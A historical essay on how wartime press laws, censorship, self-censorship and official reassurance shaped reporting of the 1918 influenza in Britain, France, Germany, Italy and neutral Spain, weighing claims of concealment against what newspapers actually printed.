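# Wartime Morale, Censorship and the 1918 Influenza

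## The war, the disease and the laws on news, 1914 to early 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, known as the Spanish flu, broke out in the last year of the First World War and killed tens of millions of people. By then every major country fighting in the war had laws and offices for controlling news. Officials used them partly to protect morale, the willingness of soldiers and civilians to go on supporting the war. In the usual account, those officials hid the epidemic or played it down to avoid frightening their own people or encouraging the enemy, and people died as a result. Good documents support parts of that account, but other parts are legend. People also cite the episode in present-day arguments about other dangers that governments treat as matters of national strength, including artificial intelligence.

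### The disease

The epidemic is usually divided into three waves, each a rise and fall in cases: a mild one in spring 1918, a deadly one that autumn and a third in early 1919. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, places the first well-documented outbreak at Camp Funston, an army training camp in Kansas with room for more than 40,000 men. Troops carried the infection across the United States by train and to Europe by ship, and it spread through the armies on both sides. Few of the sick died. At the end of August, a far more dangerous form appeared at almost the same time in three ports thousands of miles apart: Freetown in Sierra Leone, Brest in France, and Boston.

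About a third of the world's population fell ill. In some places the disease killed one patient in twenty or more, compared with at most one in a thousand in an ordinary influenza epidemic of the period. Influenza is normally most dangerous to infants and the old, but in 1918 it also killed great numbers of adults between 20 and 40, the ages from which armies drew their men. A graph of deaths by age therefore looks like a W, with a third peak in the middle.

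Scientists still argue about the reason. Some think that people born after the influenza epidemic of 1889 had been exposed to a different type of the virus in childhood, which left them poorly prepared for this one. Others suspect that strong young immune systems overreacted and filled the lungs with fluid. Humphreys finds better support for bacterial pneumonia as the final cause of most deaths. In this account, the virus destroyed the lining of the airways, which let in bacteria that a healthy body would have kept out.

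The death toll is uncertain. Faust, Lin and del Rio (2020), in *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City*, use the standard figures of about 50 million worldwide and 675,000 in the United States. Humphreys also gives 50 million or more for the world, but counts some 550,000 American deaths up to Easter 1919. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, gives a world range of 25 to 100 million, and one estimate elsewhere is as low as 17 million. Researchers often work from excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected for that place and season, so their results depend on how well clerks recorded deaths. In Japan, earlier estimates from death records ran from 257,000 to 481,000. Chandra instead used population counts for each prefecture and estimated a loss of about two million, at least four times as many. Most of the doubt about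 the world total comes from weak records of this kind, and little of it comes from wartime secrecy.

### What a doctor could know

In 1918 nobody knew what caused influenza, but many doctors wrongly believed it was a bacillus (a rod-shaped bacterium). The Berlin bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer had announced this as the cause in January 1892, and his claim shaped how a generation of physicians thought about the disease. *‘A Most Protean Disease’*, a history of medical ideas about influenza before the war, explains that the claim appealed to doctors because they could not treat the disease rationally without knowing its cause. Yet the bacillus never met Koch's postulates, the standard tests for proving that a particular germ causes a particular disease. In 1922 the London pathologist Robert Donaldson thought that no organism had won such wide acceptance on such poor grounds.

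Some doctors doubted during the epidemic that Pfeiffer's bacillus caused influenza. In *A Contribution to the Bacteriological Study of B. Influenzae*, published in a French medical journal in October 1918, Barbie and Leclerc pointed out that the bacillus also turned up in tuberculosis patients and in some cases of meningitis, though it was supposed to be specific to influenza. Others made vaccines from it anyway. They killed the bacillus, sometimes mixed in other bacteria, and injected the result into patients or the inmates of orphanages and asylums. Nobody regulated these trials, and Humphreys relates that most researchers who published declared their vaccine a success, whatever it contained. Researchers did not prove that a virus caused influenza until the 1930s.

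Doctors had no cure, no working vaccine and no reliable laboratory test, but they could still observe the disease and count cases. At the start of the autumn wave, a physician in Boston who saw healthy soldiers dying predicted that the disease would cross the country, infect 30 to 40 per cent of the population and kill one in twenty of those infected. A later estimate that at least a quarter of Americans were infected was fairly close to his prediction.

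Barbie and Leclerc described the epidemic as rather mild in May and June 1918, with severe complications afterwards. An official who called it ordinary influenza in June was probably repeating what doctors had seen on the wards, but the same description is much harder to excuse in October.

### Who controlled the news

Britain governed its press through the Defence of the Realm Act (DORA) of 1914, which let ministers make regulations without going back to Parliament each time. The consolidated version, reprinted by the World War I Document Archive as *The British Defense of the Realm Consolidation Act* (1914), gave them power to stop false reports and reports likely to cause disaffection. In practice, the limits on the press depended on how the regulations were worded. On 14 August, The London Gazette (1914), the government's official journal, published Regulation 21, which forbade reports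 likely to create "disaffection or alarm" among troops or civilians. It applied only in and around defended harbours, although read alone it looks like a national ban on frightening news.

The London Gazette published the general rule, Regulation 27, on 1 December. It covered the whole country and did not contain the word "alarm". It banned false reports and any report likely to cause disaffection, hinder the forces, damage relations with foreign powers or prejudice recruiting, training or discipline. Ministers rewrote it in May 1916. The new text, also published in The London Gazette, extended protection to the forces of Britain's allies, covered plays and films, and made it an offence merely to possess a document whose publication would break the rule. Truth was no sure defence, since an accurate report could still harm recruiting. An editor would have had more to fear from the clause on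 recruiting, training and discipline for describing sickness in a training camp than for describing it in a town. Offenders at first faced a court-martial and up to life imprisonment. *Censorship* (Demm, 2017), a comparative study of the belligerents, reports that civilian authorities took over the cases from June 1915 and the maximum penalty fell to a £100 fine or six months in jail.

Day to day, editors dealt with the Press Bureau. Hansard (1914) records a minister telling the House of Commons on 10 August 1914 that the Bureau would distribute naval and military news and that newspapers would consult it about items better kept private. Sorrie's *Censorship of the Press in France*, a thesis that also compares the French system with those of neighbouring countries, lists among the Bureau's other aims preventing news likely to cause "needless alarm and distress" among civilians. Causing alarm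 was not an offence under the nationwide regulation, but preventing it was part of the censors' job. Only telegrams had to go through the censors. Many editors also chose to submit articles, because the regulations were vague and an article was safe to print once it had been cleared.

France went much further. Its law of 5 August 1914 banned military and diplomatic information and, in the translation given by 1914-1918-Online's *Press/Journalism (France)* (2014), anything that could have a "regrettable influence" on the mindset of the army and population, which could cover almost any bad news. Elsewhere, 1914-1918-Online lists the legal penalties as fines and imprisonment, but in practice a newspaper risked seizure, or suspension for up to six months. Every newspaper had to show its pages to the censors before printing. More than 400 censors worked at the Press Bureau in Paris over the course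 of the war, and another 5,000 in the provinces. Printers scraped the forbidden lines off the metal plates, so readers saw white gaps. Even so, the Press Bureau complained that newspapers had published 319 of 1,076 censored articles in the year to July 1917.

In Germany the army controlled censorship. The Prussian Siege Law of 1851 came into force on 1 August 1914 and allowed regional commanders to suspend free expression in speech, print and pictures. A central censorship office opened in Berlin in early 1915 and became part of a larger War Press Office that October, but the commanders treated its instructions only as guidelines. Most papers could print ordinary articles without submitting them first, and censors read them afterwards. According to Sorrie, the penalties were a warning, a period of compulsory review before printing, or a suspension, often of only a few days. Editors seldom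 needed punishing, since nearly all their war news came from the high command or from Wolff, the main news agency. Outside Bavaria they could not leave blank spaces where text had been cut, because the authorities did not want ordinary readers to notice the censorship.

Italy entered the war in May 1915 and introduced censorship by a decree of 23 May. A Press Office in Rome sent daily instructions to the prefects, the government's representatives in the provinces, whose staff read newspapers before they were printed. The authorities could suspend papers that broke the rules, and did so 103 times in 1917, compared with 56 suspensions in France. The Sacchi decree of 4 October 1917 added severe penalties for defeatist propaganda, a term vague enough to worry anyone reporting bad news.

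The United States declared war in April 1917 and at first relied on persuasion. On 13 April President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information under George Creel, a former journalist. Creel's rules for the press were voluntary and, by Demm's account, covered only military affairs. He relied more on supplying newspapers with large amounts of material. The committee issued some 6,000 press releases in about eighteen months, and by one estimate in Smithsonian magazine's *How Woodrow Wilson’s Propaganda Machine Changed American Journalism*, its material filled at least 20,000 newspaper columns a week.

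The threats came from Congress. The Espionage Act of 15 June 1917, whose formal title begins *An Act To punish acts of interference with the foreign relations*, made three things criminal in wartime:

- wilfully spreading false reports in order to hinder the armed forces or help the enemy
- causing or attempting to cause disloyalty, mutiny or refusal of duty in the forces
- wilfully obstructing recruitment

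The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine, twenty years in prison, or both. A separate clause allowed the death penalty for anyone who published information about the numbers or "condition" of the forces, but only if they intended it to reach the enemy.

Congress widened the law on 16 May 1918 with *An Act To amend section three, title one, of the Act* (1918), known as the Sedition Act. It banned "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the flag or the forces. It also banned saying or doing anything to obstruct the sale of government bonds, apart from giving honest advice to investors. This protected the Liberty Loans, bonds sold to the public in organised drives to pay for the war. The penalties stayed the same, with two additions. The Postmaster General could cut off a suspect's mail, and federal employees, including doctors, were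 to lose their jobs at once if they used "unpatriotic" language.

None of these American provisions mentioned disease, and a truthful article about an epidemic was not a false report. But the offences depended on intent, which was mostly judged by patriotic officials. *Espionage Act 40 Stat. 451 (1917)*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 2,000 prosecutions and at least 1,050 convictions, numbers that could discourage even editors who had broken no law.

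### How news failed to appear

Censors were responsible for only part of what went unreported. Prior censorship, in which officials review a text before it is printed and can cut or ban it, is the easiest kind to prove because it leaves gaps in the printed text. Maurice Genevoix's war novel *Sous Verdun* was published with blank spaces in 1916 and in full in 1925. By comparing the two editions, historians can see that the censor removed a dying soldier's question about what he had done to deserve being killed.

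Prosecution comes after publication, but it also frightens people who are never charged. When Britain was an American ally, Robert Goldstein, an American film producer, received a ten-year sentence for a film about the War of Independence that showed atrocities British soldiers had committed.

Self-censorship is an editor's or doctor's own decision to leave something out, out of patriotism or fear of punishment. The French socialist daily *L'Humanité* did not dare report its own party's assembly of July 1915, which had passed a resolution against the war. Such decisions seldom leave a written record, and they could be hard to tell apart from official orders. Sorrie found that under Georges Clemenceau, who became prime minister in November 1917, his aide Georges Mandel often gave editors informal advice, sometimes by telephone, before they submitted their drafts. As a result, the archives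 hold fewer written orders from that period. A lack of written orders is therefore poor evidence that the press was free, and a newspaper's failure to mention an epidemic does not by itself prove that a censor cut anything.

Official reassurance, finally, means public statements in which authorities make a danger sound smaller than they know or suspect it to be. It can work without a censor as long as newspapers are willing to print what they are given. When the French and British stopped the German invasion at the Marne in September 1914, the German army retreated in haste and left 50,000 prisoners behind. Its communiqué described the retreat as a strategic rearrangement of the right wing and listed captured French guns.

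### Morale in the spring of 1918

In December 1917 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told a newspaper editor, "If people really knew, the war would be stopped tomorrow." He had reason to worry, because that year French soldiers had mutinied, hungry Italians had rioted before their army was routed at Caporetto, and Russia had gone through two revolutions. Germans and Austrians had relied on turnips to get through the winter. In Britain, demand for a negotiated peace had grown so strong that from November the government required a censor to approve pamphlets about the war and the making of peace before they were published.

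On 21 March 1918 Germany attacked in the west, hoping to win before American troops arrived in strength. Its armies advanced 20 kilometres in three days and took 40,000 prisoners, but nearly 40,000 Germans were killed or wounded on the first day. In the same week a new long-range gun began shelling Paris. The Press Bureau ordered newspapers to print nothing about the explosions, then allowed sober reports, then banned all mention of the gun. By 2 April papers could list the victims, though not their addresses. In Sorrie's view, the censors had changed their method. During the failed French offensive of 1917 they had held back bad news until it was undeniable; now they let editors admit retreats in vague terms, provided they also printed something encouraging.

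They were less relaxed about trouble at home. Munitions workers struck in Paris from 13 May and in the Loire, an industrial district in the south-east, from 18 May. Some called for peace and a few for armed revolt. On 23 May strikers at Saint-Étienne tried to stop soldiers from boarding trains to the front. The government arrested 43 people and kept nearly all news of the unrest from the rest of the country, and censors checked the post to stop families from telling soldiers about it. French doctors were seeing the first, mild cases of influenza in these same weeks.

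## Britain, France, Germany and Italy: what the censors cut, 1916 to 1918

More than a year before those cases, British army doctors in northern France were studying a lung disease that killed young soldiers in much the same way as influenza would in the autumn of 1918. They published their findings in the medical journal *The Lancet* after a censor removed the name of the hospital.

### The army hospitals at Etaples and Rouen

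Etaples is a small town on the Channel coast. During the war it had about a dozen British army hospitals with some 20,000 beds, close to the army's largest ammunition depot and its largest reinforcement camp. In December 1916 two doctors there, John Hammond and William Rolland, noticed patients with an unusually deadly form of bronchitis. Sir John Rose Bradford, a senior physician who inspected hospitals across the Western Front, encouraged them to investigate. A pathologist, Thomas Shore, joined them at the end of January 1917. *The ‘Spanish’ influenza pandemic* (Gill and Oxford, 2026) uses War Office records to reconstruct their work.

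During February and early March the three men autopsied every soldier at Etaples who died of something other than wounds, 156 in all. They found purulent bronchitis, which fills the airways with pus, in 71 of the bodies, or 45.5 per cent. It was the main disease in 45 and a secondary one in 26. Patients usually died on the fifth or sixth day, often with cyanosis, a bluish colour in the face from lack of oxygen. The doctors also tested sputum from 20 patients and found Pfeiffer's bacillus in 17 samples. They concluded that the bacillus caused the disease, and wrote in July 1917 that the disease had become "almost a small epidemic".

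Adolphe Abrahams, Herbert French and other army doctors at Aldershot, in southern England, published a similar report soon afterwards. They had seen scores of cases, and about half the patients had died. They guessed that the disease began as influenza and that bacteria then killed the patient.

Gill and Oxford checked whether the disease had also reached other bases by looking at deaths in Rouen, a hospital centre about a hundred miles away. They listed the patients with surnames from A to H who died there between October 1916 and May 1917 of causes other than wounds. The records gave a definite cause for 154 of the 226 patients listed. Gill and Oxford classed 63 of these 154 deaths, or 41 per cent, as respiratory disease that Hammond might have called purulent bronchitis. The same method at Etaples gave 50 deaths out of 94. At Rouen the weekly deaths peaked around New Year and again in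 late February, and had stopped by May.

These figures are weaker evidence than Hammond's. His team autopsied every body, while the recount depends on which records survived and how two modern researchers read the diagnoses. Forms for the same patient could give different diagnoses. Private Walter Scott arrived at Etaples in January 1917 with a fever and a cough, seemed to recover, then relapsed and died on 15 February. His death certificate gave the cause as lobar pneumonia, but his Canadian doctor wrote influenza on the case sheet, with pneumonia as a complication. The War Office asked the hospital for a report on the case, which it very rarely did, but the archives contain no explanation for the request.

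### Why no warning followed

None of these doctors warned that an influenza pandemic might be on its way. Gill and Oxford suggest three reasons.

Many physicians did not regard influenza as a distinct or important disease. A 360-page textbook on lung diseases, published in Leipzig in 1916, had no substantial entry for it. As late as May 1918, the head of a large army hospital in France still wrote of "so-called 'influenza'".

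Doctors also expected influenza to spread quickly through whole towns, as it had before, but this disease spread slowly even in wards full of weakened men.

The third reason is censorship. Hammond's published title gave his hospital's location only as "in France", and according to Gill and Oxford no newspaper could print the word "Etaples" until 1918. After the war, the editor of the British official medical history complained that doctors had published few papers during it, and blamed "general military policy". Gill and Oxford think Bradford probably saw similar cases on his tours of other hospitals. Hammond could not have published a comparison without revealing how many men were dying at each base, so in their view both men kept quiet.

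The censor's removal of the military base's location from the title is documented. Gill and Oxford infer that the censor also influenced what the doctors chose to write, and they acknowledge that this is an inference. They cite no letter, order or deleted passage to support it, and even Bradford's visit to Rouen is a guess. The published papers also count against any ban on the subject, since the censor let through a detailed account of a new and deadly disease. Hammond's team named the supposed influenza bacillus as the cause, and Abrahams and his colleagues explicitly suggested influenza.

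Historians also dispute whether the disease was influenza. One objection, made in a recent history of the pandemic, is that there are no records of outbreaks among civilians in northern France at the time, although soldiers and townspeople at Etaples mixed constantly. Gill and Oxford reply that a bird virus that has only just begun infecting people grows deep in the lungs and spreads poorly between people. They compare it with the H5N1 bird influenza in Asia in 2003, which could kill more than 40 per cent of patients without spreading widely. They also note that Abrahams and French, who treated patients in both years, wrote in October 1918 that the two diseases were "fundamentally the same".

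That is a serious clinical opinion, but doctors cannot identify a virus from symptoms. Only preserved lung tissue could settle the question. Some glass slides from Etaples turned up in a family's attic about fifteen years ago, but nobody can yet open them without destroying the tissue.

Gill and Oxford believe a warning would have saved lives, because the bacteria that caused most influenza deaths were already familiar. Sir Almroth Wright, who ran an army laboratory at nearby Boulogne, had earlier vaccinated tens of thousands of South African miners against pneumonia. He reported that unvaccinated men caught it nearly three times as often and died of it five times as often. Gill and Oxford think Wright's team could have made such vaccines on an industrial scale in 1917, though they accept that nobody could have supplied the whole world. Wright's results need some caution, since most vaccine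 researchers of the period reported success. The argument also assumes that the army would have acted on a warning about a disease that was killing relatively few men.

### Stoicism in the British press

When influenza spread through Britain in the summer of 1918, most newspapers treated it lightly. Honigsbaum (2013), in *Regulating the 1918–19 Pandemic*, attributes this mainly to the attitudes of owners, editors and doctors. His chief example is Lord Northcliffe, who owned *The Times*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Evening News* and controlled roughly 40 per cent of the English newspaper market. Northcliffe also became the government's director of overseas propaganda in February 1918, so ministers rarely needed to tell him what to print.

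Northcliffe's papers encouraged hatred of Germany and praised stoicism. Honigsbaum sees this stoicism as partly a performance. Fear had come to seem disloyal, so people acted unafraid, which may have helped them feel braver. He finds the same attitude in a letter the poet Wilfred Owen, then an army officer in Yorkshire, sent his mother on 24 June. Owen told her that a third of his battalion and about 30 officers had the Spanish flu, then joked that it was "much too common" for him to take part in.

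Many doctors also believed that fear weakened the body and made infection more likely, and a health pamphlet of 1902 had told readers that keeping an easy mind was one of the best ways to avoid influenza. On 6 June 1918 the *Daily Mail*'s medical correspondent advised readers not to feel "any great dread" of the disease and to "maintain a cheery outlook on life". He also warned that its complications could be very serious. Such writing served the war effort but was also ordinary medical advice, so a historian cannot easily tell which purpose the writer had in mind.

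### Newsholme and the duty to "carry on"

Arthur Newsholme was the official best placed to warn the public. He was chief medical officer of the Local Government Board, which was responsible for public health in England and Wales. The Board had ordered a national investigation during the influenza pandemic of 1889 to 1893, but in the summer of 1918 it did not investigate the disease or ask doctors what they were seeing.

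On 13 November 1918, two days after the Armistice, Newsholme told a meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine that he had considered issuing a memorandum on influenza that summer but had decided against it. There were, he said, "national circumstances in which the major duty is to 'carry on'". This is the clearest British evidence that an official put the war ahead of a health warning, though Newsholme withheld the advice himself and no censor was involved.

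Newsholme did make some public statements, however. As the epidemic spread and chemists reported a rush for quinine, he began to brief the *Daily Mail*, which published his first on-the-record statement on 25 June. He told people to go to bed as soon as they felt ill, to stay isolated for at least four or five days, and to beware of a relapse, which could be worse than the first attack. He called general isolation measures "impracticable" and described the epidemic as less severe than that of 1889 to 1892, which was true at that point. On 24 June the paper had told readers with influenza not to "carry on", because they would infect others. The advice in the *Mail* that week was therefore the opposite of what Newsholme's later phrase suggests.

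Newsholme had other reasons for holding back besides morale. The war had taken many of his staff, and more than half of Britain's medical personnel were on military duties. Honigsbaum also cites the historian Michael Bresalier, who argues that Newsholme had little faith in preventive measures and preferred to leave research to the War Office and the Medical Research Committee. But George Newman, chief medical officer of the Board of Education, listened to the November speech and in his diary called Newsholme "vacillating" and "incompetent".

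Newsholme's decision is easier to defend for June, when few patients were dying, than for the end of the summer. In August a more dangerous influenza appeared among Allied troops. The Medical Research Committee, the War Office and the Army Medical Service exchanged confidential letters about it, and some writers feared a second wave. Honigsbaum does not say whether Newsholme saw these letters. Newsholme's public memorandum did not appear until the third week of October, when people were already dying in large numbers.

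### What British newspapers printed in the autumn

Lloyd George, the prime minister, was the most prominent early patient of the second wave. He fell ill in Manchester on 12 September and spent ten days in bed in the town hall. His valet later said it had been "touch and go". His doctor and several friendly newspapermen, including C. P. Scott, hid how ill he was from the public. Scott was the editor of the *Manchester Guardian*, and Lloyd George had told him that the truth would stop the war. His newspaper joked that the prime minister had caught a "severe chill" in a downpour. *The Times* left out several of the doctor's bulletins and on 18 September announced that Lloyd George was recovering. Honigsbaum writes that *The Times* "censored" the bulletins, but by this report's definitions it was self-censorship, since he describes editors cooperating with a doctor and mentions no official order.

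Honigsbaum also writes that concern about sickness in the armies "failed to make it past the military censors". American forces in northern France recorded about 11,000 new influenza cases in September. When the troopship *Olympic* reached Southampton on 21 September, the military authorities had to requisition beds in a nearby isolation hospital, and 41 of the 119 severe cases died. Few such incidents appeared in the newspapers, "whether by accident or design", and Honigsbaum cites no censorship order. Censors probably did stop some of this news, though this is unproven. The Germans could have used sickness rates to estimate how many men could fight, and the wartime regulations gave censors ample grounds to withhold them.

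News about civilians was much freer. On 3 October *The Times* carried a report from Glasgow's medical officer of 66 deaths from influenza and 65 from pneumonia. A week later it reported that 14,000 people were ill in Cape Town and described a "national calamity" there. Honigsbaum counted 17 articles on influenza in *The Times* in June and July and 93 in October and November. The count for the *Daily Mail* rose only from 21 to 29, but its autumn articles were far longer and by late October shared the top of the main news page with war news. Both newspapers printed the weekly death figures, which reached 4,482 for England and Wales in one week at the end of October. The *Mail* also reported that 1,400 police officers and 1,000 telephone operators were off sick.

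Criticism of the government also appeared in print. When Newsholme finally issued his memorandum, *The Times* remarked in an editorial that it would have been better to lock the stable door before the horse escaped. Five days later, it demanded that somebody be made "answerable for the nation's health". Both pieces appeared before the Armistice, while the press laws were still in force.

Writers continued to tell the public to be brave. On 31 October the medical correspondent of *The Times* called a stout heart "a great safeguard" and described "alarmists and defeatists" as "the allies of the epidemic". A reader of the *British Medical Journal* complained that newspapers were upsetting people's breakfasts by publishing the enormous number of deaths, so censors were evidently not keeping the figures out.

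Even so, the idea of a British blackout has lasted. Honigsbaum (2023) states in a note to *The "Spanish" Flu and the Pandemic Imaginary*, a review of historical writing on the pandemic, that influenza news was subject to censorship in Britain and other Allied countries. He cites a collection of essays and his own earlier book, but mentions no censorship order. But his newspaper counts from 2013 suggest that coverage was light in the mild summer wave, that there was some concealment in September, and that reporting was extensive from October.

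### France

French censors were better able to impose a blackout because they saw every newspaper before it was printed. Zylberman (2006), in *Comme en 1918 ! La grippe « espagnole » et nous*, writes that military censorship suppressed news of the epidemic everywhere except Spain, but he cites no order. Omari (2020), in *La propagation de l’épidémie*, examined two rival dailies in the southern city of Montpellier, the Catholic and monarchist *L'Éclair* and the republican *Le Petit Méridional*. She attributes the lack of early reports to the general ban on demoralising news and to the German spring offensive, which took up most of the space.

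The censors did not ban the subject of influenza. On 28 May more than twenty French newspapers, including *L'Éclair*, reported that it was sweeping through Spain. A month later *Le Petit Méridional* ran its first article on the disease, announcing in the headline that the "boches", a rude word for Germans, had the flu. The British correspondent who sent the article from army headquarters on 26 June added that the health of British and American troops was still excellent. Two days earlier, Owen had described his own battalion falling ill in Yorkshire.

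French journalists were slower to admit that the disease had reached France. On 30 July a columnist in *L'Éclair*, Jules Véran, joked that the Spanish flu must have given up at the closed border, and claimed that the country had never been healthier. But people were already dying of it in Brittany, as Jacqueline Sainclivier shows in her chapter of the Société d’histoire et d’archéologie de Bretagne's *Épidémies en Bretagne du Moyen Âge au XXe siècle* (2021). Eight men had died at a naval depot in Brest that month, and four workers at the railway workshops in Rennes. Véran may not have known, since doctors did not have to report influenza and often wrote "pneumonia" or "congestion of the lungs" as the cause of death.

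Reports of French cases followed within weeks. On 21 August, *Le Petit Méridional* described outbreaks in the Saône valley and at Saint-Flour. On 3 September, *L'Éclair* printed a health officer's figure of 2,000 cases during August in the fortified zone around Toulon, a major naval port. A strict ban on news of sickness at military bases would surely have stopped that report. The national daily *Le Figaro* had reported in August that influenza was worse in France than anywhere else in Europe, according to Balinska and Rizzo's *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* (2009).

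The best evidence comes from Brest. President Raymond Poincaré visited the port in mid-August, and a local newspaper, *La Dépêche de Brest*, reported that he had toured the influenza ward. The paper called the epidemic deadly but said it was clearly declining. In fact it was getting worse, and the naval hospital had been turning away new patients since 10 August.

On 24 September a Breton member of parliament, Gustave de Kerguézec, told the Chamber of Deputies that more than 450 men had died in the ports of Brest and Lorient. He accused the navy of calling up recruits without proper precautions and then sending infected men home, where they died and spread the disease to villages without doctors. Three large regional newspapers carried the speech the next day. Sainclivier finds this remarkable and sees it as a sign that censorship had relaxed under Clemenceau. She adds that people in the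 two ports already knew about many of the deaths, so there was little left to hide. Because fewer written orders survive from Clemenceau's time in office, the printed speech is valuable evidence of what officials allowed.

Officials still tried to calm people. On 20 August a councillor in Loire-Inférieure, the area around Nantes, asked for an army doctor after three deaths in his district. The prefect agreed, but told the council that influenza had hardly touched "our healthy and vigorous population" and was mainly a problem in Switzerland and elsewhere. On 18 September the Interior Ministry told prefects that the disease could become extremely serious and asked them to have doctors report cases. The Loire-Inférieure prefect did not require doctors to report cases until 15 October.

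#### Deaths, funerals and closures

By early September some people near Montpellier believed that officials had stopped registering deaths to avoid frightening the public. A columnist in *Le Petit Méridional* denied it on 7 September, writing that one of the newspaper's reporters went through the town's registers every day and was furious to hear people call the statistics false. The columnist admitted that influenza had killed some people but wrongly claimed that it was really dangerous only to people who were already seriously ill. Four years of visible cuts in the newspapers may have made the rumour easier to believe.

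Newspapers did report new rules for funerals. On 28 October *L'Éclair* reported stricter measures for undertakers in the nearby port of Cette, now Sète. Two days later it published an order from the mayor of Montpellier that sought to limit infection by closing theatres and cinemas, shutting cafés at seven in the evening and banning religious ceremonies likely to draw a crowd. One of its journalists mocked the order the next day, saying it came rather late and that influenza was apparently afraid of sunlight. In January 1919 the newspaper published the city's totals for the previous year, 1,661 deaths and 611 births, and blamed influenza for about half of the difference.

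Fear of the public's reaction did more damage in decisions about closures. Zylberman describes how the Academy of Medicine and the health council for the Paris region asked for theatres and other public places to close, but the prefects refused because they did not want to annoy people. Eight ministries shared the work, and this disorganisation made things worse. When deputies attacked the government on 25 October, the junior minister responsible for public health protested that he was answering for services he did not control.

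Optimism about the epidemic lasted almost until the end of the war. The poet Guillaume Apollinaire wrote that the end of the epidemic was in sight (La Vie des idées, 2020) a few days before he died of influenza on 9 November.

### Germany and Italy

The evidence for Germany is much thinner, and some of it comes from French sources. *The Spanish Flu in 1918-1920 in Some French Newspapers and Bulletins* (Kanat, 2020) cites a French press bulletin of 19 July 1918 that reported many influenza patients in Mannheim, Karlsruhe and Ludwigshafen. The bulletin seems to have been part of a series that summarised German newspapers. If so, German editors were openly reporting civilian outbreaks that July.

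A French medical author of the time claimed the opposite in a text reproduced in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Grippe espagnole ou grippe allemande*, writing that Prussian rule concealed epidemics and silenced any newspaper that revealed too much. His accusation is poor evidence of what German censors did in 1918, because he was trying to persuade readers that influenza had come from Germany, and the German cases he described from personal experience dated from 1905.

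Newspapers on the Allied side printed far wilder stories. In June a writer in *The Times* suggested that the epidemic had come from a German experiment in germ warfare. In October *L'Écho d'Alger*, a newspaper in French Algeria, claimed that German chemists had put the germs in tinned food. These stories could frighten readers at least as much as a list of deaths, but they also gave them another reason to hate the enemy.

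German officials did speak to the public about the disease in at least one city. Balinska and Rizzo mention that Leipzig restricted social gatherings and advised people on how to protect themselves, although observers thought neither did much good. Officials could hardly have done this while hiding the epidemic, but they could still have played down the number of deaths.

Italy had strong reasons to control bad news after the defeat at Caporetto. In February 1918, according to Demm, the government placed its censors under the official in charge of propaganda abroad. The epidemic that followed was among the worst in Europe. *The impact of pandemics on labour organization*, a study based on an Italian company's archive, gives estimates of 300,000 to 600,000 deaths above the pre-war level in the autumn and winter of 1918 to 1919. The range is wide for ordinary reasons, such as missing records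 and wrong diagnoses, and Italian doctors did not have to report influenza.

Figures in *The Socio-Cultural Factors Influencing the Level of Public Compliance with Infection Control* show how suddenly influenza struck Italy. In Lazio, the region around Rome, it killed 0.6 people per 10,000 in 1917 and 114.7 in 1918. Across Italy, total deaths in June and July 1918 were slightly below the average for those months in 1911 to 1913, so officials had no general rise in deaths to hide until August, when deaths were 10,329 above average.

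Death rates cannot show what officials did with the news after that. Any order about influenza would probably have gone through the prefects, so historians could look for one in the prefects' files and compare those files with local newspapers from the same dates.

### The four countries compared

In the table below, "asserted" means that an author claims censorship of influenza news without citing an order.

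| Country | Order known | Evidence | What still appeared in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A censor cut the name of Etaples from a medical paper in 1917. No order against influenza news is known. | The published title, as Gill and Oxford describe it. Wider censorship: asserted by Honigsbaum in 2013 and Honigsbaum in 2023. | Medical papers in 1917, Newsholme's advice in June 1918, and weekly death figures and criticism of the government in October |
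| France | A general ban on demoralising news. No specific order on influenza is known. | The press law of 1914 and Omari's study of two dailies. A military blackout: asserted by Zylberman. | Cases at Toulon, the speech about deaths at Brest and Lorient, and rules on funerals and closures |
| Germany | No specific order on influenza is known. | Concealment: asserted by a French medical author of the time, in Le Quotidien du Médecin. | Probably reports of outbreaks in three cities in July, judging by the French bulletin that Kanat cites |
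| Italy | Unclear. General press instructions and the 1917 decree against defeatist propaganda applied. | Death statistics, which cannot show whether censors cut anything | Unclear |

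## Neutral Spain and the name "Spanish flu", May to July 1918

French and British editors were slow to admit that influenza had reached their own countries, but they could write freely about influenza in Spain, which had declared its neutrality in July 1914. The usual explanation of the name "Spanish flu" starts from this contrast. Stetler (2017), in *The 1918 Spanish Influenza*, a study of the epidemic in Philadelphia, gives the simplest version, that the countries at war censored news of the disease, Spain did not censor its press, and newspapers around the world picked up the Spanish reports. Much of this is right, but Spain did have censorship, its people died at a slightly higher rate than Europeans in general, and the disease was not named after Switzerland, which was also neutral.

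### Madrid in May

The first Spanish newspaper report of the epidemic was probably a short article in the Madrid daily *El Liberal* on 21 May 1918, according to *Epidemic Expressions*, Davis's (2009) thesis on how Spanish newspapers covered the disease. The article described a mild epidemic that kept patients in bed for three or four days and looked likely to kill the doctors through overwork. The writer said theatres were suffering most and joked that, if this went on, there would be nobody left to sing "Soldado de Nápoles". Historians often start their accounts with 22 May, when the epidemic was a headline in another Madrid newspaper, *ABC* (Trilla, Trilla and Daer, 2008, *The 1918 "Spanish flu" in Spain*).

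*ABC* called the epidemic benign in its headline the next day. It reported that army doctors had not thought it necessary to send sick soldiers to hospital, and that some people blamed the epidemic on the digging of Madrid's first underground railway. It also said readers could protect themselves by giving up fruit, salad and raw vegetables. *El Sol*'s first report, also on 22 May, began with the Madrid garrison, where many soldiers had a disease that doctors had not yet diagnosed. In a country at war, a censor would have had good reason to stop an article about sickness in the capital's barracks.

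On 25 May, *La Vanguardia* of Barcelona printed a statement by Dr Marañón, a well-known physician, that the disease looked like influenza. *ABC*, *El Liberal* and *La Vanguardia* had the largest circulations in Spain, at roughly 100,000 copies each, so the news was widely available.

Spanish press coverage was also reassuring. On 23 May a Dr Eleizegui wrote on the front page of the *Heraldo de Madrid* that the disease was extremely mild, and explained that he was saying so at the outset to calm the public. He had no war effort to protect, and the evidence at that point supported him. The *Daily Mail*'s similar advice two weeks later is therefore weak evidence of a wartime motive.

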